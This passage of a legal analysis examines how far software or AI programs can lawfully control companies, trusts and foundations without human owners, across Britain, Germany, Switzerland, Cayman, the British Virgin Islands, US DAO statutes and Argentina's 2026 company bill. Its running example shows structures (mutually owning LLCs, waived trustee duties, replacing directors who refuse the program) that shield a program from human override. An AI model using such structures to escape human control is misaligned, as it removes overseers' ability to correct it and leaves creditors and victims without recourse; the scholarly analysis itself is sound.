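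The authors take some encouragement from *Salomon v. Salomon* (1897), in which the House of Lords accepted what was in effect a one-man company, although many people had believed the statute did not allow one. They expect British law to be similarly practical about software. But Salomon's company had the seven shareholders the statute then required, six of them relatives with one share each. The case therefore better supports an LLP with two corporate members than one with none.

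### The German company without members

German lawyers have argued about memberless companies for more than a century. The usual private company in Germany is the *Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung* (GmbH), which dates from 1892. A GmbH can lose its last member by buying, inheriting or redeeming its own shares. In 1915 Max Hachenburg argued that such a company, now known as a *Kein-Mann-GmbH* or "no-man company", could last indefinitely.

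According to Bayern and colleagues, most German scholars accept that a GmbH can exist without members for a transitional period before it dissolves. They disagree about whether dissolution begins automatically unless a resolution stops it, or only when someone starts the process. A few scholars argue instead that any step that would leave a GmbH without members is void, but this is hard to apply when a sole owner dies and leaves the shares to the company.

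The rules on share purchases don't prevent this. A GmbH may buy its own shares only if they are fully paid for, and it may not use money it needs to preserve its share capital. Marta could satisfy the second condition by selling her shares to the company for one euro.

One objection to a permanent memberless GmbH is that it lacks a working body to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that software can make them. This is only a partial answer, because members also appoint and dismiss the managing directors, and a program does not gain those powers by being able to make decisions. The reply also does not address the objection that such a company would be a way around the law of foundations, which have no owners. Bayern and colleagues themselves ask whether rules for the end of a company's life should support one that is meant to run for ever.

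Scholars also disagree about who can own a GmbH. Bayern and colleagues read the statute's phrase "one person or several persons" as requiring a human member. LoPucki found that another entity can be the member, and he is right, because the same statute uses the narrower term "natural person" for directors and German companies routinely own GmbH subsidiaries. A GmbH is therefore easier for software to control than Bayern and colleagues' reading suggests, since Kestrel LLC could own one.

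LoPucki is less convincing when he says that none of the eight foreign jurisdictions he studied permits memberless entities. For Germany, he cites a rule that founders must submit a list of shareholders when they register the company. The rule means that a company needs shareholders at registration, but it doesn't cover what happens if the last one leaves.

### How far a German director can follow software

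Only a human can be the managing director of a German GmbH. In 2017 some objected that this rule was unconstitutional, although the Constitutional Court had recently upheld a similar restriction. Even if the objections succeeded, they would open the post to other companies but not to programs. Bayern and colleagues add that a litigant might invoke human dignity against an entity that gave software legal rights, but they doubt that constitutional judges would ban such entities in advance.

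The human director can agree to follow software to a considerable extent, because the members of a GmbH may give binding instructions to its managing director. Suppose Jonas manages Kestrel GmbH. Its member could order him to sign every lease that the program approves at up to €300 a month. But no instruction could excuse him from keeping proper accounts or filing for insolvency in time. If the program approved more leases after the company had run out of money, he would have to refuse to sign them.

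Software would therefore have more control over a GmbH with an owner than over one without. LoPucki notes that members can remove a managing director at any time, so if Kestrel LLC were the only member, the program could instruct Jonas and dismiss him if he disobeyed. In a memberless GmbH, the articles might still require Jonas to follow the program, but no member could enforce them, so the final decision would be his.

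Bayern and colleagues conclude that a human member must "chaperone" the software in a GmbH. But the statute most clearly requires a human director, who does not have to own a share in the company.

### Switzerland and the duties a board cannot give away

It is harder to argue that a Swiss company limited by shares (*Aktiengesellschaft*) can own all its own shares. Bayern and colleagues explain that the company may not vote its own shares, so if it held all of them, nobody could vote at the annual meeting. The same problem arises if a subsidiary owns all of its parent's shares. A company also may not normally buy back more than 10 percent of its share capital, though the penalties for exceeding the limit are mild.

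A Swiss company must also have at least one human director, and the board cannot delegate its ultimate oversight of the company. It can delegate daily management, however. Bayern and colleagues found nothing in Swiss law that forbids a company from letting software make management decisions, though the directors bear most of the risk.

Suppose Beat is the only director of Kestrel AG. He properly delegates daily management to an experienced manager, who signs bad leases that cost the company 200,000 francs. Beat is liable only if he was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising her. If he had left the leases to an AI program instead, a court might refuse to treat that as a lawful delegation and judge him as though he had made each decision himself.

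The shareholder could promise to cover any claims against Beat. Bayern and colleagues think this protection might make a director comfortable letting the software take even the decisions that the law reserves for the board. The software would then control the company in practice but not in law, because Beat could change his mind at any time. Much the same is true of a Swiss GmbH, except that most scholars think its managing officers do not get the lighter standard of liability even when they delegate to humans.

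The Swiss Code of Obligations also requires that at least one person who lives in Switzerland be able to represent the company. This person can be a director or a senior manager and need not own shares. If Beat lived in Delaware, Kestrel AG would need another human who lived in Switzerland.

If a Swiss company lacks a required organ, such as a board, a court can set a deadline for correcting the defect, appoint the missing people or an administrator, or dissolve the company and order its liquidation. Shareholders and creditors can apply to the court, and the commercial register can refer a case to it. A British company that loses its last human director risks a fine at first, while a Swiss one could soon have a court-appointed administrator who can overrule the program.

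A Swiss foundation has no members to remove, but it needs a human board too.

### LoPucki's claim about most kinds of entity

LoPucki's survey is too narrow to support his claim that software can lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of entity in most countries. For each of the eight foreign jurisdictions, he reported only on the form most open to software, so the survey cannot show whether software could control most forms. Later in the article he concludes that software could control at least one type of entity in most jurisdictions, in some cases only by hiring humans or using a structure of several entities.

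The word "lawfully" is also doubtful. LoPucki argues that in most of these places the required humans are mere agents whom the software can instruct and replace. His best example is the Indian LLP, whose two designated partners mainly have to file documents and answer for penalties. He makes exceptions for Switzerland, where managing directors have duties they cannot give up, and for China, where a company's supervisor serves a three-year term. But he also accepts that shareholders break the law almost everywhere if they dominate directors in this way. The German GmbH fits his claim better than he suggests, since its members may lawfully instruct the managing directors. In a British or Swiss company, the software would need directors willing to neglect their duties.

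His narrower conclusion holds up fairly well in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, provided that an American LLC can exist without human owners. Each country lets a foreign entity own a local company, so a founder could make such an LLC the owner and hire the humans that local law requires.

| Form | Owner needed | Human manager needed | How close software can come to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| British private company | Yes, and it cannot be the company's own subsidiary | Yes, at least one director | A software-run American LLC can own it, and for now corporate directors can outvote the human |
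| British LLP | Two members to form it, but no automatic end if both leave | No, though members must approve the accounts | Very close with two software-run LLCs as members, subject to identity checks |
| German GmbH | Yes, though most scholars accept a temporary gap | Yes, at least one managing director | A software-run owner can instruct and dismiss the director, who keeps some duties |
| Swiss company limited by shares | Yes, at least one shareholder | Yes, at least one director, and a representative living in Switzerland | Control in practice only, through a director willing to risk liability |
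| Swiss GmbH | Yes, at least one member | Yes, at least one managing officer, and a representative living in Switzerland | Control in practice only, with a greater risk for the managing officer |

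## Foundations, purpose trusts and other entities without owners

A founder who wants a company without a human owner may not need a memberless LLC. The law has long let people set property aside for a purpose, so that nobody has the right to sell it for their own benefit or keep the profits. If a foundation owned Kestrel Vending LLC, Kestrel would have a member, and the dispute between Bayern and Scherer about the 90-day limit would not matter. But these arrangements need people to look after the property, and those people might interfere with Marta's program.

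### Foundations in Switzerland, Germany and Liechtenstein

A foundation is a legal entity that consists of property dedicated to a purpose. A Swiss foundation can never have members, as Bayern and colleagues point out, so Marta would have no owner to remove. The foundation may run a business, but not only for profit. A vending network that sold cheap food to hospital visitors would probably qualify. The purpose can be eccentric, but a foundation that existed only to keep a program running might be invalid because it would benefit nobody. Marta could avoid that problem by naming the network's customers as the people the foundation serves.

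A Swiss foundation must have a board. The Swiss government expects at least three members, and the commercial register's rules allow only humans, although some scholars dispute this. The founding deed could tell the board to use a program to run the foundation's machines, but the board would still have to oversee the results and could overrule the program. A public authority also supervises the foundation for as long as it exists, and could ask the board why it had not overruled the program.

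German law is broadly similar. A foundation must have a board, and lawyers generally accept that a company can sit on it. A state authority must approve the foundation and continues to supervise it. This supervision helps explain why some German scholars object that a permanent GmbH without members would circumvent foundation law.

Liechtenstein is more flexible. Its foundations need a council of at least two members, which can be companies, and the state does not normally supervise foundations for private purposes. However, the council must usually include a professionally qualified trustee. Marta could appoint an LLC that follows her program as the other member, but she would still need a professional willing to serve with it.

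### The Cayman foundation company

The Cayman Islands has a form that is closer to an ordinary company. Under the *Foundation Companies Act (2025 Revision)*, a foundation company may lose all its members without any effect on its existence or powers, provided that its memorandum, the founding document, allows this and it still has at least one supervisor. This rule is explicit, whereas Bayern had to infer a similar one from what the uniform LLC act leaves out. A foundation company's objects also need not benefit anyone, so a company that existed only to run a program would not face the Swiss objection.

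The supervisor can be a weak check. By definition, a supervisor needs only an unconditional right to vote at general meetings and may have no power or duty to supervise. A director can be the only supervisor unless the company's constitution forbids it. The model constitution attached to the act covers what happens when a director or supervisor goes into liquidation, so evidently a company can hold either role. The model also requires two directors and, after the founder's death, two supervisors who are not directors, but a founder does not have to adopt it.

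Marta could put her instructions in the company's bylaws. They might require the directors to sign every lease of up to $300 a month that the program approves. The Cayman Islands statute obliges directors to follow the bylaws as far as the constitution and the law permit, provided the company can meet the resulting liabilities. Signing those leases would then be part of the directors' job, but they would have to refuse any lease that was illegal or that the company could not afford.

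The company must also have a locally licensed secretary at all times. It may not accept a gift until the secretary confirms that there appears to be no objection under the laws on money laundering and terrorism. The secretary would therefore have to clear a $40,000 donation from Marta before the company could accept it.

If the directors "are not dealing with its business" and nobody has used the constitution to solve the problem, the Grand Court can replace them or wind up the company. A director who reads each lease before signing it is dealing with the business, but one who lets the program apply his signature and never looks at the results may not be. The directors and officers have a duty to bring such a problem to the court, but a director who has stopped paying attention is unlikely to do so. A supervisor can also apply, and so can the secretary unless the constitution removes that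 right.

Founders of blockchain projects already use this form. Nina Reiser's research, summarised by the University of St. Gallen (2026), lists the Cayman foundation company and the Guernsey purpose trust among the structures DAOs commonly choose, although neither fully suits them. According to Mourant's *Amendments to Cayman Islands company law coming into force*, a foundation company can now convert into an exempted company, a standard Cayman form that has shareholders. Marta would need to make sure nobody could use this conversion to give the company an owner.

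### Trusts for a purpose

In a trust, a trustee holds the legal title to property and must use it as the trust deed directs, normally for the benefit of particular people. The trust itself is not a legal entity. English courts have generally refused to uphold trusts for non-charitable purposes because nobody could enforce them. They make a few exceptions, such as trusts to maintain a monument or care for an animal.

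Several legislatures have solved this problem by providing for an enforcer, a person who can take the trustee to court for neglecting the trust's purpose. Some still limit how long the trust can last. The District of Columbia Code's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* allows enforcement for no more than 21 years, which might be long enough for a trust that runs vending machines but not for one that maintains a permanent archive.

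Delaware's section on purpose trusts has no such limit, and in August 2025 the state gave founders more control over enforcement. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, the deed can give one enforcer the sole right to enforce the trust, and can waive the enforcer's usual fiduciary duties of loyalty and care in deciding whether to do so. If no enforcer is willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one.

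The Cayman Islands has its own version, the STAR trust. The Global Legal Post's *Cayman Islands* explains that a STAR trust can serve any purpose that is neither illegal nor contrary to public policy, that only its enforcers can enforce it, and that an enforcer can be a company. An article on Mondaq acknowledges that some have questioned how effective enforcers are, but attributes this criticism to a limited understanding of their role. According to Chambers' *STAR Trusts*, the Grand Court confirmed in April 2024 that an enforcer may ask it to approve a momentous decision about a trust.

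A trust deed can do much to make a trustee follow software. Under the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions*, a trustee is not liable for relying in good faith on the deed's express terms. The deed can also require the trustee to follow an adviser's directions. The adviser must be a person, so a program cannot serve, but an LLC that follows the program probably could.

### Orphan companies

For decades, banks have relied on companies without ordinary owners, which lawyers call orphan companies. In a securitisation, a bank sells a pool of loans, such as mortgages, to a new company, which pays for them by issuing bonds. Investors want the company to survive if the bank fails, so the bank does not own it. Instead, a professional trustee, usually itself a company, holds the company's few shares on trust for a charity or a purpose.

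An orphan company typically has no staff, and its contracts determine almost everything it does. If the mortgages bring in $1 million one month, the contracts might direct the first $20,000 to the firms that handle the paperwork, the next $600,000 to the senior bondholders and the remaining $380,000 to the junior ones. A computer can calculate these payments, and no director has to choose who gets paid. The bondholders usually promise not to force the company into liquidation, much as the members of Bayern's LLC would promise not to seek its dissolution.

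An orphan company still needs directors, who often come from a firm that supplies them to many such companies. Some jurisdictions allow all the directors to be companies, but a British orphan needs at least one human director. The contracts bind the company, but the directors keep their own legal duties. If borrowers stop paying and the company can no longer meet its debts, the directors must decide how to handle its insolvency. Orphan companies are good evidence that a business can run for years on fixed rules with no active owner. They are weaker evidence that a business could run for years under a program that makes new decisions every day, since investors accept the arrangement partly because they know the rules in advance.

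### A trust that holds Kestrel's only share

Trust legislation in the British Virgin Islands suits Marta's plan unusually well. Suppose she forms Kestrel Vending (BVI) Ltd, with a single share. Its internal rules require the director to sign each lease that the program approves at up to $300 a month. She transfers the machines, the server and the code to the company, and gives the share to Tradewind Trustees, a licensed firm, to hold for the purpose of keeping a vending network running under the program. Owen becomes the director and Helen agrees to be the enforcer.

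A trustee that holds every share in a failing company is normally expected to intervene. The Government of the Virgin Islands' *Virgin Islands Special Trusts Act* (2021), known as VISTA, reverses this if the trust deed adopts it. Tradewind must then keep the share even if Kestrel loses money through "speculative or imprudent activities". It may not try to wind Kestrel up, and it has no duty of care over Kestrel's affairs. It can step in if someone with a recognised interest in the trust complains on a ground that the deed permits, but the deed "need not specify any", and Marta's does not.

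Owen is best placed to stop the program because he can refuse to sign a lease. But VISTA lets the deed set rules for appointing and removing directors, so Marta can require Tradewind to replace any director who refuses to follow the program. Tradewind would not have to check on Owen and would need to act only once it had actual notice of his refusal. Owen would still owe duties to Kestrel, and these might require him to refuse a ruinous lease even if Tradewind would then replace him. British Virgin Islands law allows a company to serve as director, so Marta could avoid depending on Owen by appointing one, such as one of her two LLCs that own each other.

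Helen would then be the last human who holds an office in her own name. She could sue Tradewind for breach of trust, but Tradewind would be following the deed's requirement to leave Kestrel alone.

She would have a better chance if she applied to change the deed. Under the Government of the Virgin Islands' *Trustee Act*, the court can alter a purpose trust "in such manner as it thinks fit", for example because the purpose has become impracticable or obsolete. The deed can take away Marta's right to apply, but the act provides no such exception for the enforcer or the trustee. Helen might ask the judge to let Tradewind appoint a human director who need not follow the program. She would have to show more than a series of bad leases, because under VISTA a director's conduct is not normally grounds for the court to intervene in the trust.

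Helen could also apply for a sale of the share if Marta decided that the program had been a mistake. Under VISTA, the court can order a sale if keeping the share is "no longer compatible with the wishes of the settlor", the person who created the trust, and it must consult Marta about this where practicable. The buyer would own Kestrel and could change its rules. Marta's exit from the trust is therefore less complete than her exit from an LLC would be.

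Helen might never learn that anything was wrong. She has a right to the trust's accounts, but the trust owns only a share, and its accounts may contain nothing about Kestrel's leases. Tradewind does not have to tell her what it knows or suspects about the company. Someone with an interest in the trust could have asked Tradewind for information about Kestrel if Marta's deed had listed permitted grounds for complaint, but it lists none.

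If Helen died and no successor was likely to take over soon, Tradewind would have to inform the Attorney General, who would have 90 days to ask the court to appoint one. Failing to report the vacancy is a crime, though the maximum fine is only $5,000. The Government of the Virgin Islands requires the enforcer to be a "person", but not necessarily a human, so Marta might try appointing an LLC from the start. The last humans with any power would then be the staff of Tradewind, which has its own right to ask the court to change the deed.

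A judge might also reject the trust from the start, because its purpose must be "specific, reasonable and possible" and must not be contrary to public policy. Running vending machines easily meets that test, but keeping a program in charge of them indefinitely might not, so a careful lawyer would state the purpose as running the machines.

### How far a founder can reduce the duties

A founder can often remove the fiduciary duties that would otherwise keep trustees and directors from following a program's disastrous instructions, so these duties do not guarantee that a human always has the final say.

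The Delaware Code lets a trust deed eliminate a fiduciary's duties, but not her liability for "wilful misconduct", which covers only malicious conduct or conduct meant to defraud or to gain an unconscionable advantage. The definition excludes negligence, gross negligence and even recklessness. Unless the deed provides otherwise, a trustee who must follow an adviser's directions has no duty to monitor the adviser or warn anyone.

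Suppose an LLC controlled by the program is the adviser to a Delaware trust, and the LLC directs the trustee to lend the whole fund to a supplier that is about to fail. The trustee can make the loan without objecting, even if it thinks the loan is foolish. It would be liable only for its own wilful misconduct, for example if it knew the supplier was a sham and made the loan to help cheat the trust's creditors.

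Removing every power to intervene is harder. Someone can still go to court over a Cayman foundation company or a British Virgin Islands trust, and a public authority supervises a Swiss foundation. None of these arrangements clearly meets the strict test for an algorithm-controlled entity, which is that no human has the legal power to overrule the software. Two LLCs that own each other come closer. But a power to intervene may make little difference from day to day if its holder has no duty to use it and receives no information. A founder who mainly wants the program left alone might reasonably prefer a trust that is clearly valid to an LLC that a court might declare dissolved.

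She could also combine the two by making a Delaware purpose trust the only member of Kestrel Vending LLC, under an operating agreement that gives the trustee no vote. Kestrel would then have a member for as long as the trust lasted. The trustee could ask a court to dissolve Kestrel if the business became unworkable, but the trust deed could free the trustee from any duty to do so. An enforcer could insist on the terms of the trust, but those terms would require the trustee to leave the program alone. A Delaware court also has less freedom than one in the British Virgin Islands to change the trust's purpose, because it can normally do so only if the purpose has become unlawful or the trust no longer serves any recognised purpose.

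## Laws that let an algorithm manage a company

Software stays in charge of a trust or foundation only if the people involved don't use their powers. Some legislatures have instead passed company laws that explicitly provide for management by software. They mostly had DAOs in mind, whose members vote with digital tokens and whose smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain, carry out the results. Members of an unregistered DAO may be personally liable for its debts, as the Ooki DAO case showed, so these laws were mainly meant to give members limited liability. Some of the wording would also suit Marta's vending program.

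### Vermont and Wyoming

A 2018 Vermont law lets an LLC that relies on a blockchain for a material part of its business register as a "blockchain-based" company and run its governance wholly or partly through the blockchain. Its operating agreement must set voting procedures for proposals to change the software and specify which participants have the rights of members and managers. Vermont's ordinary LLC law governs most other matters, including dissolution. The statute so adds little to Bayern's construction, though it helps answer Lauren Scholz's doubt about whether such agreements are definite enough to enforce.

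Wyoming went further in 2021, when its DAO supplement to the LLC statute let a company choose to be "algorithmically managed", meaning that a smart contract managed it. Under this law, Marta would not have needed Bayern's argument to put her program in charge. If the contract conflicted with the company's articles, the contract usually prevailed.

The company still needed at least one member, and an algorithmically managed company could form only if its smart contracts could be updated. The statute did not specify who had to hold the power to update them, so this requirement did not guarantee human control. Marta could have given that power to Plover, the LLC that follows the same program.

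A Wyoming DAO dissolved if it approved no proposals and took no action for a year, so one whose program signed leases every month would not dissolve on this ground. It also dissolved if an event specified in its code or articles occurred, or if the Secretary of State found that it no longer had a lawful purpose. A majority vote of the members could dissolve it only if it was member-managed.

Wyoming dropped the algorithmically managed category in 2022. Management now belongs to the members, or to the members together with any smart contracts, so software can no longer be the sole manager under the DAO statute. The DAO form is now stricter about this than an ordinary LLC is on Bayern's reading, and a founder who wanted no human in management would do better to avoid it. The rule about updating now covers every smart contract that a DAO company uses.

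### Laws that followed

In 2022, Tennessee and the Marshall Islands passed DAO laws that borrowed heavily from Wyoming's original law. Each lets a company with members leave its management to software. Tennessee calls the form a "decentralized organization" and kept Wyoming's requirements that the code can be updated and that a company dissolves after a year without activity. The Marshall Islands also requires identity checks on large holders. These laws go further than ordinary LLC law by expressly accepting software as a manager, but they go no further on ownership.

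Utah's law, passed in 2023, treats a DAO as a legal entity of its own kind. At least one individual must organise it, and its software must be open source and have gone through quality checks. A DAO needs no conventional managers, but the law's conditions suit a token-holders' fund much better than a company run by a commercial AI model, whose developer usually keeps the code and training secret.

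In 2024 Wyoming added the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association. It can govern itself through smart contracts and may do business, but it must use its profits for a nonprofit purpose and have at least 100 members. A founder acting alone could not form one unless she could fill most of the memberships with shell companies.

None of these laws expressly lets a company continue for good without members, which is the permission that Bayern's construction most needs.

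### Argentina's "automated" company

On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to replace the country's whole company statute. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, describes a company run by AI agents in which human shareholders are optional, but adds that the bill still requires a human representative and a human promoter. Some legal commentary reads the bill as also requiring human administrators.

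The text partly supports each account. The published version of the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* is headed *anteproyecto* (preliminary draft), but its articles on DAO companies match those in the bill sent to Congress in number and substance.

Article 14 applies the label "Automated Company" to companies of any type, rather than creating a new type. The label covers a company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other "human resources" for its ordinary operation. The company must declare this in its bylaws and include the word *Automatizada* in its name. It is liable with its own assets for damage that its systems cause.

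Those words concern staff, and they leave the rules on owners and administrators in place. A company needs one or more persons as members, and the bill recognises only humans and legal entities as persons. Under article 88, one or more humans or legal entities administer the company. If a legal entity is the administrator, article 92 requires it to appoint one human to do the job permanently, and the entity shares liability for what that human does. Every automated company would therefore have a human administrator, or a human acting for a corporate one.

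Article 102 lets administrators use AI to make decisions, but they remain liable and must configure and supervise the system. Suppose Kestrel Vending LLC owns an Argentine automated company and appoints Sofía as its administrator. If she never tests the program and the program signs several ruinous leases, the company can sue her for carelessness. She would not be liable for every bad lease, because the bill rules out liability without fault.

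Kestrel could normally dismiss her at any time without giving a reason, so the software would have about as much influence as it has over a German GmbH that it owns. Article 14 allows software less than its name suggests. Delaware does not require an LLC that manages another LLC to appoint a human to do the managing.

### Argentina's DAO company

Articles 258 to 265 of the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional text are more radical because they create a new type of company, which may be "totally or partially" autonomous and follows the rules in its founding document or its protocol. The bill defines a protocol as the technical and governance rules that determine how the company works, "whatever the technology", so an AI program on an ordinary server might qualify if it is essential to the company's governance and more than an administrative tool.

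Article 260 requires one or more humans as legal representatives, which is not the same as requiring human administrators. The representatives bind the company in acts that "require human intervention", but the DAO articles do not list those acts. The bill's general rules, including article 88 on administrators, apply to a DAO company only where they are compatible with its form. A court could decide that even an autonomous company must have an administrator, but that would be hard to reconcile with a type of company whose protocol may make all the decisions. The more natural reading is that the law would require a human to sign for the company but not to manage it.

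The representative could have less power than Sofía has in the automated company. Sofía is liable only for intentional wrongdoing, abuse of her powers, or breaking the law, the bylaws or the instructions of the competent body. Suppose the founding document makes the protocol that body. If the protocol accepts a foolish but lawful lease that needs a human signature, Sofía may breach her duties by refusing to sign it.

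The promoter is the person who signs the founding document and arranges the company's formation. Stanciuc calls this a human role, but article 261 requires only a "person", and the bill generally writes "human person" where it means a human, so a company could probably be the promoter. The promoter has unlimited liability, but only for obligations taken on to form and register the company, and only until the company is registered and takes them over. The subheading of Stanciuc's article, which describes a human "on the hook for its debts", therefore overstates the protection for creditors.

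The founding document does not have to name any members, and the promoter need not be one. But the protocol must ensure that only people or entities with verified identities can acquire a stake, and keep each stake linked to its holder's identity. If it doesn't, the registry can refuse or cancel the registration. The bill's general definition of a company also requires at least one person, so a DAO company with no members would have a weak legal basis.

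Under both forms, a legal entity can hold the shares, so human shareholders are optional. An AI cannot be a shareholder under either form because the bill does not make software a person. Both forms still require a human officeholder, who supervises the software in an automated company but may only represent a DAO company.

The code need not be alterable. If a company replaces its protocol, it must register the change within 30 days. The special grounds for dissolution are:

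- it has become permanently impossible to run the main protocol;
- the company has lost access to the protocol for good, through no fault of its members;
- a change to the protocol has removed or undermined the identity checks;
- an event specified in the founding document or the protocol has occurred.

The third ground takes effect only when the company registers the change. If a program removed the identity checks without registering the change, that would not dissolve the company, although the registry could cancel its registration if it found out. That might be difficult to discover, because officials would need a court order to inspect any part of the protocol that is a trade secret. The departure of the only human representative is not a ground for dissolution.

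The Argentine bill would let a founder give a protocol full control of a company whose owners had no power to overrule it. Bayern's method of doing this in an ordinary LLC requires a carefully drafted operating agreement, but the bill would make such a company a recognised type. Unlike Wyoming's law, the bill would not require that the code can be updated. Its only requirements beyond Delaware's are a human representative and identified members.

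### The government's retreat

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation and the bill's sponsor in the cabinet, told senators on 24 June that there was no reason to think "non-human" companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill then stalled until the governing party revived the committee debate in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). Ricardo Nissen, a specialist in company law, told the committee that the bill as a whole was "the enshrinement of cheating" (ANDigital, 2026, *Drástica advertencia por la nueva Ley General de Sociedades*).

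Some opposition is about provincial powers, not AI. In *Resolución Nº 14*, the Senado de Corrientes objects to several articles, including those on company registers.

On 19 August the government backed down on automated companies. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that these companies would have to add a responsible person. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, promised that "physical" people would be responsible for them. But El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) also reports her saying that the administrative body should include at least one legal entity competent to control the automated systems.

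If a legal entity is enough, the concession changes little for automated companies, since article 88 already requires a human or an entity to administer them and article 92 requires a human behind the entity. It would matter far more for DAO companies, because the bill does not clearly require them to have an administrator. El Día concludes that companies with no human participation are now ruled out, but whether they are depends on wording that Bullrich had not yet produced.

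The bill was still in committee on 27 September, when the Spanish news agency EFE published a report by Pessarini (2026), *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*. The experts she consulted feared that Argentina would become a laboratory of "artificial impunity". One of them, Oscar Soria, co-founder of the think tank The Common Initiative, called legal personality for an autonomous AI entity irresponsible, dangerous and perhaps "the last" idea humanity would have. Pessarini traces the bill to academic work by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic. She also reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, have responded to the bill.

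Under the bill, only the company would be a legal person, so Soria's objection does not quite apply. But the worry about impunity fits the DAO company well. If its protocol harmed someone, the victim could claim against the company's assets, but the representative would usually not be liable if she had followed lawful instructions, and the promoter's liability would have ended at registration. The bill sets no minimum capital specifically for a DAO company. A court could disregard the company's separate personality and make its members or controllers pay if they had used it to break the law or defeat other people's rights, even without proof of intent. The victim would then recover only what those members or controllers could pay.

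### A rival bill built on human responsibility

A competing bill, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would allow automated companies but is based on the principle that every company must have at least one identifiable, responsible human who lives in Argentina. It would give automated companies full legal personality and limited liability, and would presume the use of AI lawful unless a statute prohibited it.

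The responsible human would answer for the lawful operation of the software and for the company's obligations to tax authorities, workers and consumers. This liability is much broader than that of a DAO company's representative under the government's bill. In return, the responsible human would be presumed diligent if the company registered its critical algorithms and kept the entry up to date, though a claimant could rebut the presumption. Larger or riskier companies would need insurance against damage caused by their systems, and all companies would have to keep records that let an investigator reconstruct important automated decisions.

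Unlike the government's DAO articles, the bill also covers a vacancy in the post of responsible human. Suppose Sofía holds the post and resigns on 1 March. If the company does not replace her within 30 days, limited liability lapses for obligations that arose while the post was empty. Administrators and members who accepted the vacancy would owe those debts personally. On a literal reading, the debts include liability for an injury on 10 March, before the deadline. A later appointment would restore limited liability only for new obligations.

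The rival bill requires DAOs to have a human contact in Argentina and to identify their real owners. A DAO that doesn't identify its owners loses its limited liability. If it operates with neither a contact nor identifiable owners, those who governed the protocol in practice or benefited from it have unlimited liability.

Kestrel and Plover, which own each other, would have trouble meeting these rules. The bill defines a real owner as a human who holds more than 10 percent of the capital or votes or who effectively controls the company. An application for registration is incomplete unless it identifies the human at the end of every chain of ownership. A company owned by Kestrel could name Sofía as its responsible human, but it would have no human to name as its real owner.

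The weak point of the automated-company articles is that they make Sofía answer for the software but do not expressly give her the right to switch it off. She would need that right in the company's bylaws, and a careful person would refuse the job without it. If the company hired someone less careful who then left, its administrators and members could become personally liable. An administrator might have savings to lose, but a member that was itself an LLC could lose only what Marta had put into it.

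## What such an entity could own, sign and claim in court

If Kestrel Vending LLC continues to exist after Marta leaves, it has the same powers under company law as an LLC with an active owner. A Delaware company gets its powers when it is formed, and nobody has to show who will use them. Kestrel is less certain to keep the constitutional rights of American companies, because judges have often justified those rights by pointing to the people behind the company.

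### Powers that come with every company

Under the Delaware Code, every corporation can own property anywhere, make contracts, borrow and lend money, hire agents, give to charity and sue in its own name. It can also set up and manage other companies, and vote any shares it owns. An LLC's powers are about as broad. The Delaware Code's *Nature of business permitted; powers* (2024) gives an LLC every power that a statute or its own operating agreement provides. If Kestrel owned shares in a snack wholesaler, its program could decide how to vote them, as long as the operating agreement treated the program's choice as Kestrel's.

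Outsiders would find it hard to challenge a deal by arguing that the company had no power to make it. Under Delaware law, a corporation's lack of power doesn't by itself invalidate a deal, and only a shareholder, the corporation (or someone acting for it, such as a receiver) or the Attorney General can raise the objection. In LoPucki's design of two corporations that manage each other, the parent has issued no shares, so it has no shareholder to object. In practice that leaves the Attorney General, who would first have to learn of the deal. The rule doesn't settle whether a program had authority to sign.

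### Rights under the Constitution

The US Constitution never mentions corporations, but they have been claiming rights under it since at least 1809. Carla Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, lists the leading cases, which include:

- *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), on contracts;
- *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), on equal protection of the laws;
- *Noble v. Union River Logging Railroad* (1893), on due process, which limits how the government can take away property;
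- *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), on unreasonable searches;
- the U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens United v. Federal Election Comm'n* (2010), on political speech.

According to Quartz (2026), the idea that corporations had constitutional rights grew from a remark by the chief justice in *Santa Clara*. The opinion itself never reached the constitutional question, but the court reporter, a former railroad executive, added the remark to his published notes.

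*Hale* protects a company from unreasonable searches but gives it no right against self-incrimination. Kestrel could object if the police seized its server without a warrant, but it could not withhold the program's logs on the grounds that they showed a crime. This limit helps with Hoel and Aguirre's worry about evidence, as long as people can read the logs.

*Citizens United* covers a company's spending on its own political messages. It does not give a company the right to contribute to a candidate's campaign, and federal law has long banned corporations from doing so.

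LoPucki also includes a right to privacy inside a company's buildings, based on a 1986 case about Dow Chemical, but Reyes notes that scholars disagree about whether companies have any constitutional right to privacy.

### Businesses that need a licence

The ban on banking still allows lending, because the Delaware Code defines banking as taking deposits or issuing notes that circulate as money. Kestrel could lend a snack supplier $5,000, but it could not hold its customers' savings or, normally, put the word "bank" in its name.

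A Delaware corporation needs the approval of the state's Department of Education before it can award degrees. The applicant must satisfy the department that it is a genuine institution with enough resources, "including personnel". A university run entirely by software would have trouble meeting the personnel requirement.

Other licences depend on people in a similar way. States license individual people to practise law, so Kestrel could hire a lawyer but could not practise law itself. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, considers an applicant's character and the citizenship of those who own or control it. An applicant with no owner would struggle to provide the ownership information. Licensing is therefore a much better check on such entities than company registration.

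### What only a human can do

Justice John Paul Stevens noted in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision that corporations "cannot vote or run for office", and nobody in the debate about software-run companies claims that such companies could. The more practical limits concern who can be an author or inventor.

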